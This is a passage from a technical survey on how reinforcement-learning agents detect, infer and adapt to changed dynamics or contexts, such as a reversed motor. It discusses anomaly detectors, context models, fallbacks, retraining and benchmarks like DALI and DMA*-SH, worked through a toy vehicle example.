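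Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the windows and the isolation forests but replaced the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(-d/σ²), where d is the sum of (latest reading - earlier reading)²

They set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on separate episodes. The mean responds to a shift in the level of the readings, and k responds to a change in their shape. Suppose the velocity of a vehicle with c = 2 alternates between 1 and -1. Its mean over ten readings is 0, the same as for a vehicle at rest. But the latest reading differs by 2 from five of the earlier ones, so d = 20 and, with σ = 1, k is practically zero. For a healthy vehicle at rest, k is about 1.25. If a vehicle with c = 1 is on a slope that adds 0.5 to its velocity at every step, the rule a = -v holds its velocity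 near 0.5, which changes the mean but leaves k unchanged.

DEEDEE equalled or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM. These results make it hard to justify using hundreds of features. However, PEDM was clearly better than DEEDEE on four of five severe changes to a simulated arm that reaches for a target, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.72. Those changes, which included altered action effects and external forces, are closer to an unseen motor than correlated noise is.

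More elaborate use of a dynamics model doesn't necessarily help either. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how likely each transition was forwards and in reverse, and found that this didn't improve detection.

### Choosing the threshold

A detector needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms, and Prashant and colleagues try to choose one with a guarantee. They train five conditional variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one. Transitions that were common in training should have small reconstruction errors. They then measure the errors on further steps in the training environment and set the threshold at a chosen quantile δ of those errors. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks' errors on a new transition exceed the threshold.

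Prashant and colleagues say that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 - δ for unfamiliar transitions. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can tell from errors in the training environment how large the errors will be in an untested context. A threshold on a single model's absolute error that catches 95% of the steps of a vehicle with c = 1.55 would also flag about 94% of the steps of a familiar vehicle with c = 1.5. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high rate of false alarms, and they use five networks partly to reduce false alarms.

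Their detector had the best overall AUROC on all four simulated tasks, between 0.76 and 0.88. Part of this lead came from detecting unfamiliar states, which some competing methods are not designed to do. When only physical parameters such as gravity, mass or torque changed, it was clearly ahead on the lunar lander task (0.71 against 0.63), barely ahead on the ant task, and slightly behind another method on the pendulum and pole-balancing cart tasks.

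Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid a tuned threshold altogether. Their detector uses a world model that summarises the past in h, receives an image x and describes the present in a latent vector z. The detector treats the image as normal as long as

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] - KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

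where h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures how far the image moves the model from what the history led it to predict. The right side measures how much the image improves a guess made without any history. In a familiar environment the history predicts well and the left side is small. After a change, the left side grows, and the right side may shrink because the model can no longer interpret the image. An alarm follows when the inequality fails.

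The new detector avoids a tuned threshold, which keeps false alarms rare but doesn't make a weak signal stronger. Its false alarm rate stayed at or below 1% in every unchanged environment, while Danesh and Fern's detector averaged about 30%. It recognised many visible changes almost perfectly, such as cars that became invisible in a road-crossing game. Its results on physical changes were uneven, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a walker with altered friction but 0.51, no better than chance, on a four-legged robot with altered damping.

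Zollicoffer and colleagues also show that an alarm can reflect a gap in the agent's exploration. An agent that had always crossed a small grid world from left to right had never seen the back of a door, so its detector flagged the view as novel. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

These detectors are hard to rank because most experiments use different tasks and anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) addresses this with a common benchmark.

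### Opening a new context

An agent that only rejects unfamiliar contexts has to reject the same one each time it returns. Some methods create a new model for it instead. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes an early method of this kind, published by da Silva and colleagues in 2006. Their agent keeps a separate predictor and policy for each environment and adds a new pair when none of its predictors is accurate enough. This protects old skills, but the agent has to learn every new context from scratch.

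A Dirichlet process replaces "accurate enough" with a probability. Suppose the agent has completed n episodes, n_k of them in context k. Before the next episode begins, the probabilities are

P(new context) = α/(n + α)

P(context k) = n_k/(n + α)

The agent assigns a higher probability to a new context when the parameter α is larger. With α = 1, this probability is 10% after nine episodes and 1% after 99. The agent then multiplies each context's probability by how well that context explains the new data.

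Suppose a driver has met c = 1 in six episodes and c = 1.5 in three, and α = 1. A new motor could have any c between -5 and 5 with equal probability. The driver pushes by -1 from v = 1 and reads a velocity of -1, as expected if c = 2. A new context has a prior probability of 0.1 and gives this reading a density of 0.1, for a product of 0.01. For c = 1.5 the prior is 0.3, but the reading is five noise standard deviations from the expected value, so the product is only about 0.0000045. A new context is therefore about 2,200 times more probable, and the driver would open one. If the reading were -0.55, as expected from a motor with c = 1.55, the old context c = 1.5 would be about 100 times more probable than a new one, and the driver would treat the motor as having c = 1.5.

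*Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to contexts that switch within an episode, as when an actuator fails. The next context depends on the present one, so each context needs its own list of probabilities for which context comes next. A hierarchical Dirichlet process makes the lists refer to the same set of contexts. A "sticky" parameter increases the probability of staying in the present context, which prevents the model from treating every bit of noise as a switch.

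After each step, the agent updates its belief b_i in context i:

new b_i ∝ p(s' | s, a, θ_i) · sum over j of ρ_ji·b_j

Here ρ_ji is the probability of moving from context j to context i, and θ_i contains the dynamics parameters for context i. The sum predicts the context before the new state arrives, and the first factor corrects that prediction.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to swing up a pole while its motor switches between normal and reversed. They allowed the model five contexts, and it correctly reduced these to the two that mattered. A policy using the model's belief about the context had an average return of 85, the same as a policy given the true context. A recurrent policy without an explicit context model and a method that treated the context as fixed within each episode both had returns of about zero. When the motor switched between full and half strength,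 the model could merge these into one context and still solve the task, because both needed pushes in the same direction.

Even a perfect model can detect a switch only from the result of an action, so the first push after a motor reverses goes the wrong way. The method also needs an upper limit on the number of contexts. Ren and colleagues could add an unseen context without relearning the rest, but the procedure was not fully automatic. The method is therefore better at finding how many contexts its training data contain than at adding new ones automatically after deployment.

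### Stopping without making things worse

Stopping in response to an alarm isn't safe for every machine. A humanoid robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, so *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies whether the robot can safely carry out its emergency stop from its current state. The vehicle has a similar problem. If the motor is reversed, braking with it speeds the vehicle up, and switching it off leaves the vehicle coasting at the same speed. A safe fallback would need a brake that doesn't depend on the motor.

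*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks to use when no action passes the robot's safety check. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. If that fails, it retraces its movements to the last state with an acceptable action, then searches more widely for a plan, and finally asks a person to take over. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses a milder sequence on two real robot arms, which pause, move slightly, then return to a state from which the task has usually succeeded. This milder sequence suits a temporary obstruction better than a permanent change in a motor.

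A fallback usually performs worse than the learned policy. In a simulation from *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the learned policy collects a moving treasure on the way to its goal, while the fallback drives straight to the goal and misses the treasure. Frequent alarms can also stop the task altogether. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested UNISafe, which treats states as unsafe when its models' predictions disagree. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate on a robot-arm task, but triggered the safety policy so often that the arm stalled. The paper's own method estimates how wrong the world model is, and lets the arm back away from a vase and then resume its task. A low collision rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the designers also report how often the robot fell back.

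### Asking for help

A person can sometimes tell the agent something it cannot infer, such as that a technician has just replaced the motor. A request for help is more useful if it identifies the problem. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives robots that follow spoken or written instructions a separate familiarity score for each input. The robot could then ask someone to check the camera if the image is unfamiliar, or to rephrase the instruction if the wording is unfamiliar. Other scores compare inputs with each other, so they can detect an instruction that names an object missing from the scene, even though the words and the image may each look normal.

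Changed dynamics are harder to describe this way, because every input may look normal until the agent acts. Help also takes time to arrive, and a vehicle whose speed doubles at every step can't wait for it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore real ones.

### Learning again

Domberg and Schildbach's 2026 robots retrain themselves when their world model makes unusually large errors. The model predicts the next 15 steps, and the system later compares them with what happened. For each state variable x, the error is

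(1/15) · sum over i from 1 to 15 of |predicted x_{t+i} - actual x_{t+i}|

The system averages this error over all state variables and computes a similar one for the reward. If either error rises more than three standard deviations above its running average, the robot starts retraining its world model and policy while it continues to operate. It excludes data from before the change because the old dynamics may no longer apply. Retraining ends when the errors, the reward and several internal measures of learning have settled.

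A simulated four-legged robot began to stumble when the motors in one hind leg lost two-thirds of their speed. On average, it walked steadily again after about four minutes of retraining. In one further run, the measures never settled and the system stopped retraining. A one-tenth-scale racing car drove jerkily and crashed when it was first moved from simulation to a real track. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes, and after roughly half an hour its reward reached the level it had earned in simulation.

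The experimenters then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% and the prediction error for the car's rate of turning rose sharply, but the average prediction error hardly changed. In an earlier paper, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, the same pair, Domberg and Schildbach (2025), had found that some changes were lost in the noise of the average error even when they were clear in individual variables. They suggest monitoring variables separately or in small groups. This would help most with local faults such as a damaged joint, whereas a change in gravity causes small errors in many variables at once.

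Retraining is much slower than updating an estimate. The vehicle's driver can identify c = 2 from one push, while the racing car needed thousands of steps to retrain. But retraining can cope with changes that no existing estimate can represent. The main objection to it is safety, since the robot has to repeat its mistakes before it learns to avoid them. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot with a damaged joint should perhaps learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so it may have to accept the risk of further damage.

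Relearning also depends on the agent encountering the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes an experiment in which lava in a grid world became safe to cross, opening a shortcut to the goal. An agent with a Dreamer world model never found the shortcut. An agent that has learned to avoid lava collects no new data about it, and its predictions along the old route stay correct, so it has no evidence that anything has changed.

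## When must an agent know which context it is in?

Encoders, causal models and detectors add work and new ways to fail, so they are worth using only if an agent does better when it knows its context. That depends on the set of contexts, because a single way of acting can work across some sets but not others. This could explain why information about the context helped Kumar and colleagues' walking robot but brought no clear gain to Ferede and colleagues' drones.

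### Contexts that need opposite actions

Biedenkapp gives a simple case in which a context-blind policy has to fail. In a given state, the hidden context c and the agent's action a are each 0 or 1. The reward is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A policy that picks a = 1 with probability p earns p on average when c = 0 and 1 - p when c = 1. If both contexts are equally common, it averages 0.5 whatever p is. An agent that sees c can earn 1 every time.

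Biedenkapp acknowledges that the example exaggerates the problem. He recommends choosing the training contexts carefully, often with a curriculum that controls which ones the agent sees and when. A curriculum may help an agent find a shared policy where one exists, but none exists in this example. Memory does help if c stays fixed, because an agent that earns nothing from a = 1 can infer that c = 1 and choose a = 0 from then on.

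The vehicle has the same problem if its motor may be normal (c = 1) or reversed (c = -1). From v = 1, a push a leads to a velocity, before noise, of 1 + a with the normal motor and 1 - a with the reversed one. The squares of these velocities average 1 + a², so any push makes the average worse, and the best context-blind driver, judged one push at a time, does not push at all.

Benad and colleagues turn this into a definition. They rescale each return between fixed low and high bounds for the task, written here as J̄. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every context-blind policy π has

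max over c of [J̄(π\*(c), c) - J̄(π, c)] ≥ ε,

where π\*(c) is again the best policy for context c. Otherwise the contexts overlap. The left side is the worst-case regret, so contexts overlap when context-blind policies can bring it as close to zero as one likes.

Taken literally, this definition is so strict that even vehicles with c between 0.5 and 1.5 are non-overlapping, because no single push stops them all. The size of the loss is more informative. With a = -v, the worst squared velocity among these vehicles falls from 1 to 0.25 after one push and to about 0.016 after three. When c can be either 1 or -1, no rule of the form a = -kv ever gets the worst case below 1. Benad and colleagues call their definition conceptual and label tasks by a looser standard, which is whether one context-blind policy can perform well in all the contexts. The rest of this section uses the looser standard.

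A less obvious rule does better with c = 1 and c = -1. Suppose the driver pushes against the motion (a = -v) at speeds from 1 to just under 2, with the motion (a = v) from 2 to just under 4, against it again from 4 to just under 8, and so on. Starting at v = 1, a normal vehicle stops at once. A reversed one speeds up to 2, where the driver pushes with the motion and so stops it. This driver has no memory, but the vehicle's speed shows that the first push went wrong.

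Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge that observations can reveal the context in this way, but don't consider it a reliable way to avoid conflicts. The vehicle example supports their view, because if the reversed motor is weaker, with c = -0.5, the same rule keeps the speed moving between 1 and 3 forever.

### How much a context-blind policy can lose

Benjamins and colleagues also argue that for any two contexts, either one context-blind policy is optimal in both, or there is a "conflict state" where the best actions differ. Therefore, only a policy that receives the context is guaranteed to be able to act optimally in every context. But even when there is a conflict, a context-blind policy may perform almost as well. At v = 1, the best push is -1 for a vehicle with c = 1 and -2 for one with c = 0.5, yet the context-blind policy a = -v brings both nearly to rest within a few steps.

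Beukman and colleagues work out the loss for one kind of problem in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*. An agent has to reach a goal whose location is the context. Entering the goal region earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by γ. If there are N goals far apart, a context-blind agent that starts in the middle has to visit them one after another. Compared with agents that know the goal, the share of the value it can expect is at most

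(1/N) · (1 - γ^(Nd)) / (1 - γ^d),

where d is the smallest number of steps between any two goals. With four goals and γ = 0.99, this limit is 87% if the goals are 10 steps apart and 39% if they are 100 steps apart. It approaches 25%, or 1/N, as the distance grows.

If the goal regions share a common area, the agent can head straight for it and keep more than γ^τ of the value, where τ is the number of steps needed to cover the radius of a goal. With τ = 5, the agent keeps more than 95%, regardless of the number of goals.

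The theorem concerns deterministic policies and changing goals, and Beukman and colleagues say it only proves that such problems exist. They expect that, more generally, a context-blind policy can do well if progress in one context is also progress in the others. Motors with c = 0.5 and c = 1.5 satisfy this condition because both slow the vehicle when the driver pushes against the motion, but motors with c = 1 and c = -1 do not.

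One of the paper's experiments used nearly the same equation as the vehicle. The change in x was proportional to c·a, and the agent had to keep x near zero. Agents were trained with c = -5, -1, 1 and 5, then tested on 201 values of c from -10 to 10. The context-blind agent generalised poorly. Agents that received c did reasonably well, and the best of them used the Decision Adapter, which the paper proposes.

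The Decision Adapter uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the context as input and generates the weights of a small "adapter" between two layers of the policy, so the context changes how the policy processes the state. The more common design appends the context to the state as a few extra inputs.

Telling the policy about the context can also harm performance. On the pole-balancing cart, where context-blind policies already generalise well, Beukman and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the context, all set to 1 in training and 0 in testing. With 20 of these numbers, an agent with the context appended to its state performed much worse. The Decision Adapter did better with 100 irrelevant numbers than that agent did with 20.

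### Uncertainty in a fully observed environment

A context can matter even if the agent's sensors miss nothing. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues make this argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). A limited set of training environments leaves several possibilities open about how a new one works. The agent should therefore consider a probability distribution over environments M, given its training data D, and maximise

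E[J(π, M)], with M drawn from P(M | D).

The agent can't observe which context it is in, so the problem is partially observable. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to name the animal in a photograph and keeps guessing until it is right. If the agent had trained on every possible photograph, it could learn one fixed answer for each and always be right. An agent trained on only some photographs will eventually misjudge one. If it has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same image, it will repeat that mistake forever, which is worse than guessing at random.

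Suppose the agent thinks that an image shows a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4.

| Way of guessing | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "dog" | 1 for dogs, but never right for cats |
| At random each time, "dog" with probability 0.55 | 1.98 |
| "Dog" first, then "cat" | 1.4 |

An agent does best with memory, and randomness is the best substitute if it has none. In ordinary supervised learning, the agent would have only one guess, so it should choose "dog" whether its confidence is 60% or 99%. In a blog post on the same work, *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) argues that generalisation is harder in reinforcement learning even in theory.

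Rahme proves that the best policy under uncertainty can also take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. Suppose the vehicle is at v = 1, and c = 1 and c = -1 are equally likely. A push of -1 leads to a velocity of 0 or 2, with an average squared velocity of 2. A push of -0.3 leads to 0.7 or 1.3, with an average squared velocity of only 1.09. A driver who knew c would have no reason to push so gently. The two outcomes of the gentle push are six standard deviations of the noise apart, so the driver can tell which motor it has and stop the vehicle with the next push.

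This argument also applies to an agent that knows its context, because recognising the context removes only part of the uncertainty. A driver trained with c between 0.5 and 1.5 and then correctly told that c = 4 may not have learned how that value affects driving.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains several policies on different samples of the training environments and combines them so that the agent acts more randomly where the policies disagree. Rahme points out that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would be suboptimal, because the agent should be random only where it is unsure. LEEP improved generalisation on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Its policies have no memory, so they correspond to the second row of the table and could still do worse than an agent that remembers its mistakes.

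### Seeing the context in CARL

Benjamins and colleagues used their CARL library to measure how much performance a context-blind agent loses. They trained one context-blind agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths, and a separate specialist for each length. The context-blind agent scored at least 30 points less than the specialists on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. A similar experiment with a pendulum showed a smaller difference.

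This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the context. The shared agent had to learn 64 tasks while each specialist learned one, and an agent that could see the pole's length would also have had to learn all 64. It is more informative to compare agents that train on the same contexts, with and without access to them. On a simulated walker in a fluid of varying viscosity, the agent that saw the context learned faster, reached a higher return and failed less often in tests. On a pendulum of varying length, seeing the context made no meaningful difference on average, and the context-blind agent was far better in part of the test range.

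Tests with two changing properties also gave mixed results. On the pole-balancing cart, seeing the context helped when the intervals between control updates were long, but it didn't make the agent reliable on combinations missing from training. When gravity and pole length varied together, the context-blind agent did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out, so one way of balancing suits many combinations and the agent gains little from seeing the context.

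In these experiments, the informed agents received the context appended to the state. Biedenkapp warns that this can change how an agent learns and may require very different training settings. Some informed agents may therefore have performed poorly more because of this design than because the context information was of little value.

### Motors that may be reversed

Most of the properties in CARL vary smoothly, unlike the reversed motors and swapped controls in Benad and colleagues' Actuator Inversion Benchmark. Their main comparison covers 14 tasks. They label nine of these non-overlapping and five overlapping.

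In two of these tasks, the agent pushes an object of varying mass to a target. Friction also varies in one task, and the motors may be reversed in the other. In new contexts inside the training range, a context-blind policy trained by domain randomisation scored 72 out of 100 with varying friction but only 17 with reversible motors. Benad and colleagues' method, DMA\*-SH, scored 81 and 78 respectively.

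A short argument explains the low score. Let J₊ be the return with normal motors and J₋ the return with reversed ones, and let -π be the policy that reverses every action of π. Running π on reversed motors is the same as running -π on normal ones, so the average return over both is

½ · [J₊(π) + J₋(π)] = ½ · [J₊(π) + J₊(-π)].

If a policy and its opposite can't both do well with normal motors, this average is low for every context-blind policy. That condition fails for the driver's rule with alternating speed bands, since the rule and its opposite both stop a normal vehicle. The pole-balancing task may be a partial exception too, because domain randomisation still scored 659 out of 1,000 there with motors that might be reversed.

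DMA\*-SH infers the context in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the last 24 or 128 steps of experience, depending on the task, into a vector z of eight numbers.
2. A hypernetwork turns z into the weights of a small adapter.
3. Three networks use these same adapter weights: a model that predicts the next state, the policy, and the network that estimates the value of actions.
4. The prediction error of the model trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The policy and the value network learn from reward, but their learning signals can't change the adapter weights.

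The last step is essential. Returns fell to nearly zero when Benad and colleagues let the policy's learning signal change the shared hypernetwork.

Sharing the weights makes sense because the model and the policy need related corrections. If the motor is reversed, the model has to reverse its prediction of what a push will do, and the policy has to reverse its push. For the vehicle, the best action is -v/c, so the context determines what the driver should multiply v by. Generated weights can do this multiplication directly. Benad and colleagues proved that a standard network with the context appended to its inputs can only approximate such a product when the context varies continuously. If the only contexts are c = 1 and c = -1, a standard network can represent the best action exactly, but they expect it to be more sensitive to noise in the estimate.

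The table shows average scores in new contexts on a scale from 0 to 1. Amago is a recurrent agent that receives no context but can remember what has happened.

| Method | Information about the context | Overlapping, inside range | Overlapping, outside range | Non-overlapping, inside range | Non-overlapping, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
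| Amago | memory | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Context appended to the state | true context | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision Adapter | true context | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DMA\*-SH | inferred context | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Benad and colleagues report that, averaged over all the tasks outside the training range, DMA\*-SH beat domain randomisation by 58.1% and the agent with the true context appended by 11.5%. DMA\*-SH's lead over domain randomisation was 97.3% on the non-overlapping tasks but only 7.3% on the overlapping ones, so the 58.1% average depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. On one overlapping task, a simulated walker with varying gravity and motor strength, domain randomisation scored 578 outside the training range, compared with 546 for the agent with the true context appended and 588 for DMA\*-SH.

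DMA\*-SH's advantage over agents given the true context appears to come from how its policy uses the context it estimates. A simpler version, which appends the estimate to the state, scored 0.59 outside the range across all tasks, slightly less than the 0.61 of the agent with the true context appended. DMA\*-SH's lead shrinks from 11.5% to 4.6% when it is compared with the Decision Adapter, which also uses hypernetworks but receives the true context.

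Amago's results show that an agent can handle reversed motors without a separate component for recognising them. On non-overlapping tasks inside the range, it performed nearly as well as the agent with the true context appended and far better than domain randomisation. However, it used many more parameters than the other methods, so it may not be the most efficient solution.

Two features of the benchmark limit these conclusions. First, Benad and colleagues assigned the labels partly by how well context-blind agents performed, so domain randomisation's poor results on "non-overlapping" tasks are partly built in. The comparison between friction and reversal doesn't have this problem, because the difference can be predicted from the argument about opposite policies. Second, both motor directions and both control layouts occurred in training, and "outside the range" refers only to new values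 of quantities such as mass, arm length or gravity. The tests therefore don't show that an agent would recognise a reversed motor if it had only driven normal ones.

### Finding out where a real task belongs

Whether contexts overlap depends on the whole set of contexts, the reward, and the limits on the agent's actions. For example, vehicles with c between 0.5 and 1.5 overlap in the looser sense, but if we add one with c = -1, they no longer do. So it makes little sense to call a robot, or a kind of robot, overlapping or non-overlapping in general.

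Training a specialist in each context and testing it in the others can mislead, because specialists may fail even when a single agent could handle every context without knowing which one it is in. Ferede and colleagues' specialist networks crashed when flying the wrong drone, yet one network flew both drones without being told which it was flying.

A better test would train three agents on the same contexts with the same amount of experience: one context-blind, one with memory, and one with the true context. The third should use something like the Decision Adapter, since appending the context can hide its value. Specialists would still be useful as an estimate of the best possible return. The outcomes would have fairly clear meanings:

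- If the context-blind agent does about as well as the specialists in every context, the contexts overlap.
- If only the agent with the true context does well, the context matters, but the agent with memory has not managed to infer it.
- If all three fall well short of the specialists, the difficulty probably lies in learning many tasks at once.

The comparison has to include performance in the worst context as well as the average. A context-blind policy that succeeds in every context proves that the contexts overlap, but one that fails may only have been trained badly. To show that no context-blind policy can succeed in every context, researchers need an argument about the task itself, such as the one about opposite policies.

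Benad and colleagues mention reversed wiring, swapped control channels and mismatched coordinate frames as natural examples of non-overlapping contexts, but all their experiments are simulated, so they don't show how often real machines face such contexts. Fault records from working fleets would give a better idea. A simple inspection could sometimes remove the problem. If a mechanic checks that every motor pushes the right way before the vehicle leaves the depot, c = -1 is no longer a possible context, and a = -v works well enough in the others.

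## Does context inference work outside the training range?

A context encoder learns from the same limited set of contexts as the rest of the agent. If it trained on motors with c between 0.5 and 1.5, nobody can be sure what it will return for c = 2, even though the driver most needs a good estimate in an unfamiliar vehicle. The policy that receives the estimate has a similar problem, because even a correct value of 2 was not among its training inputs.

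### An estimate that stops at the edge

Suppose the encoder is accurate inside the training range but its output never leaves that range. It returns 1.5 for any stronger motor and 0.5 for any weaker or reversed one. If the driver uses this estimate ĉ to choose a = -v/ĉ, the vehicle follows

v' = (1 - c/ĉ)v + noise.

The table shows the number that multiplies the velocity at each step. The vehicle settles only if this number lies between -1 and 1.

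| True c | Estimate ĉ | Multiplier with the estimate | Multiplier with the fixed rule a = -v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | -0.33 | -1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | -1.67 | -3 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

At c = 2 the estimate is wrong but still very useful. With it, the vehicle nearly comes to rest in three steps, whereas under the fixed rule it would swing back and forth forever. At c = 4 the driver loses control either way, but more slowly with the estimate. The fixed rule works up to c = 2, and the limited estimate extends this to c = 3. With a reversed motor the estimate does harm, because the encoder returns the weakest motor it can, so the driver pushes twice as hard in the wrong direction.

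Stopping at the edge of the training range is a fairly mild failure. A real network might instead return 0.5 for c = 2, which would make the multiplier -3.

A correct estimate may not help either, because the policy must also respond to it correctly. The ideal push is -v/c, but suppose the policy has learned a straight-line approximation, with the strength of the push falling from 2v at c = 0.5 to 0.67v at c = 1.5. This works well in training, where it removes at least two-thirds of the error per step. Beyond the training range, the line falls to zero at c = 2, so a driver with the correct value doesn't push at all. At c = 4, the driver pushes with the motion and multiplies the speed by almost 12. The same policy would have stopped the c = 2 vehicle if its encoder had wrongly returned 1.5.

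### How DALI infers a context

In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) tested inference well outside the training range. Their method, DALI, adds a context encoder to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on runs simulated in that model. Dreamer represents the present with two vectors. The vector h is a running memory of the episode, and u (the label used here) is a compressed description of the latest observation, given h.

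Dreamer could infer the context by itself, since h can store evidence from many steps. Röder and colleagues argue that h has limited room and must also keep track of motion and noise, so evidence about gravity may arrive late or get lost. DALI's separate encoder turns the last K observations and actions into a context estimate z. It learns by predicting the next observation o from the current one, the action a and z, with the forward-dynamics loss

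‖o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, z_t)‖²

where f is a small prediction network. One version adds a second loss that aligns z with the world model's state:

‖u_t - A·z_t‖² + ‖z_t - B·u_t‖²

A and B are learned matrices, so each vector must be roughly recoverable from the other. This prevents the encoder from returning the same z for everything. The drawback is that u also changes with the ball's position or the walker's posture, which are not part of the context.

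The estimate z can enter Dreamer in two ways. In shallow integration, only the network that computes u receives z, so the memory and the policy get context information only indirectly. In deep integration, the memory, the predictors of observations and rewards, the policy and the value network all receive z directly. Röder and colleagues report results only for the shallow version, which consistently performed well. They suspect that shallow integration makes the agent less sensitive to errors in z.

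They also prove a theorem about how much z can reveal. For any small δ, an encoder can reach

I(c; z) ≥ (1 - δ)·h(c)

from windows whose length grows only with log(1/δ)/λ. I is mutual information, h(c) is the entropy of the context (not the memory vector h), and λ measures how quickly distant moments of an episode become independent. In their example, about 64 steps are enough, compared with an episode of 1,000.

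This theorem assumes that every context comes from one distribution, that similar contexts have similar dynamics, and that the agent explores enough to tell any two contexts apart. A motor from outside the training range violates the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that the encoder works in new contexts. Röder and colleagues also acknowledge that the result concerns information, not the policy's performance.

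The theorem can fail to provide a useful guarantee even inside the training range, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. If c is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, h(c) is the logarithm of the range's width, log 1 = 0, and the theorem guarantees only that the information is at least zero. Expressing c as a percentage would raise h(c) to log 100, or about 4.6, without changing the vehicle.

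### A ball in a cup and a walking robot

The more useful evidence comes from experiments on two tasks. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity varied between 4.9 and 14.7 in training, and the tests outside this range went down to 0.98 and up to 19.6. The string was 0.15 to 0.45 long in training and 0.03 to 0.6 in the tests. The second task used a simulated two-legged walker with the same range of gravity. Its motors had 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal strength in training and 0.1 to 2 times in the tests.

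The comparison included two agents from *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) that receive the true gravity or string length instead of an estimate. The contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM) gives this value to Dreamer's memory, predictors, policy and value network, which corresponds to deep integration. A simpler version only appends it to the observation, which corresponds to shallow integration.

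Inside the training range, all agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on Ball-in-Cup. The table shows their scores when every varied property was outside that range. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

| Agent | Source of information about the context | Ball-in-Cup, state readings | Ball-in-Cup, images | Walker, state readings |
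|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with domain randomisation | its own memory | 0.198 | 0.139 | 0.751 |
| Dreamer with the context appended | true context | 0.227 | 0.187 | 0.702 |
| cRSSM | true context | 0.278 | 0.242 | 0.749 |
| Best DALI version for each task | estimate | 0.372 | 0.273 | 0.781 |

DALI clearly came first on Ball-in-Cup, but its score was about 60% lower than inside the training range. With state readings, it scored 88% higher than Dreamer, a gain that looks large mainly because Dreamer's score was so low. The probability that a random DALI run beats a random Dreamer run is above 0.6, which Röder and colleagues call moderate. On the walker, where the new motor strengths were closer to the training range, DALI scored only 4% higher than Dreamer.

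Agents given the true context sometimes scored higher than DALI. On the walker with images, the agent with the context appended scored 0.777 outside the training range, against 0.758 for the best DALI version. When only one of Ball-in-Cup's two properties was outside the range, DALI scored slightly higher than cRSSM with state readings (0.683 against 0.670) but lower with images (0.603 against 0.625). The alignment loss improved DALI's scores on Ball-in-Cup but usually lowered them on the walker, so a designer would have to decide whether to include it before seeing the new contexts.

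To see what z contains, Röder and colleagues shifted one of its eight numbers at a time and had the world model predict what would follow. When they shifted the number whose changes were easiest to detect, the model predicted that a freely swinging ball would swing faster and apparently on a shorter string. That number therefore mixed gravity with length, which is understandable because a pendulum's period depends on their ratio. The shift was only one standard deviation, so the test shows that z affects the predicted physics in a sensible direction, but not that the encoder responds correctly to a gravity of 19.6.

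### Why the true context can fail

Surprisingly, an estimate of the context could be more useful than the context itself. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true context overfit to the training values. The straight-line driver shows how this could happen. A true value outside the training range leads to a response the policy was never trained to give, whereas an estimate that stays near the training values keeps the policy to responses it has learned.

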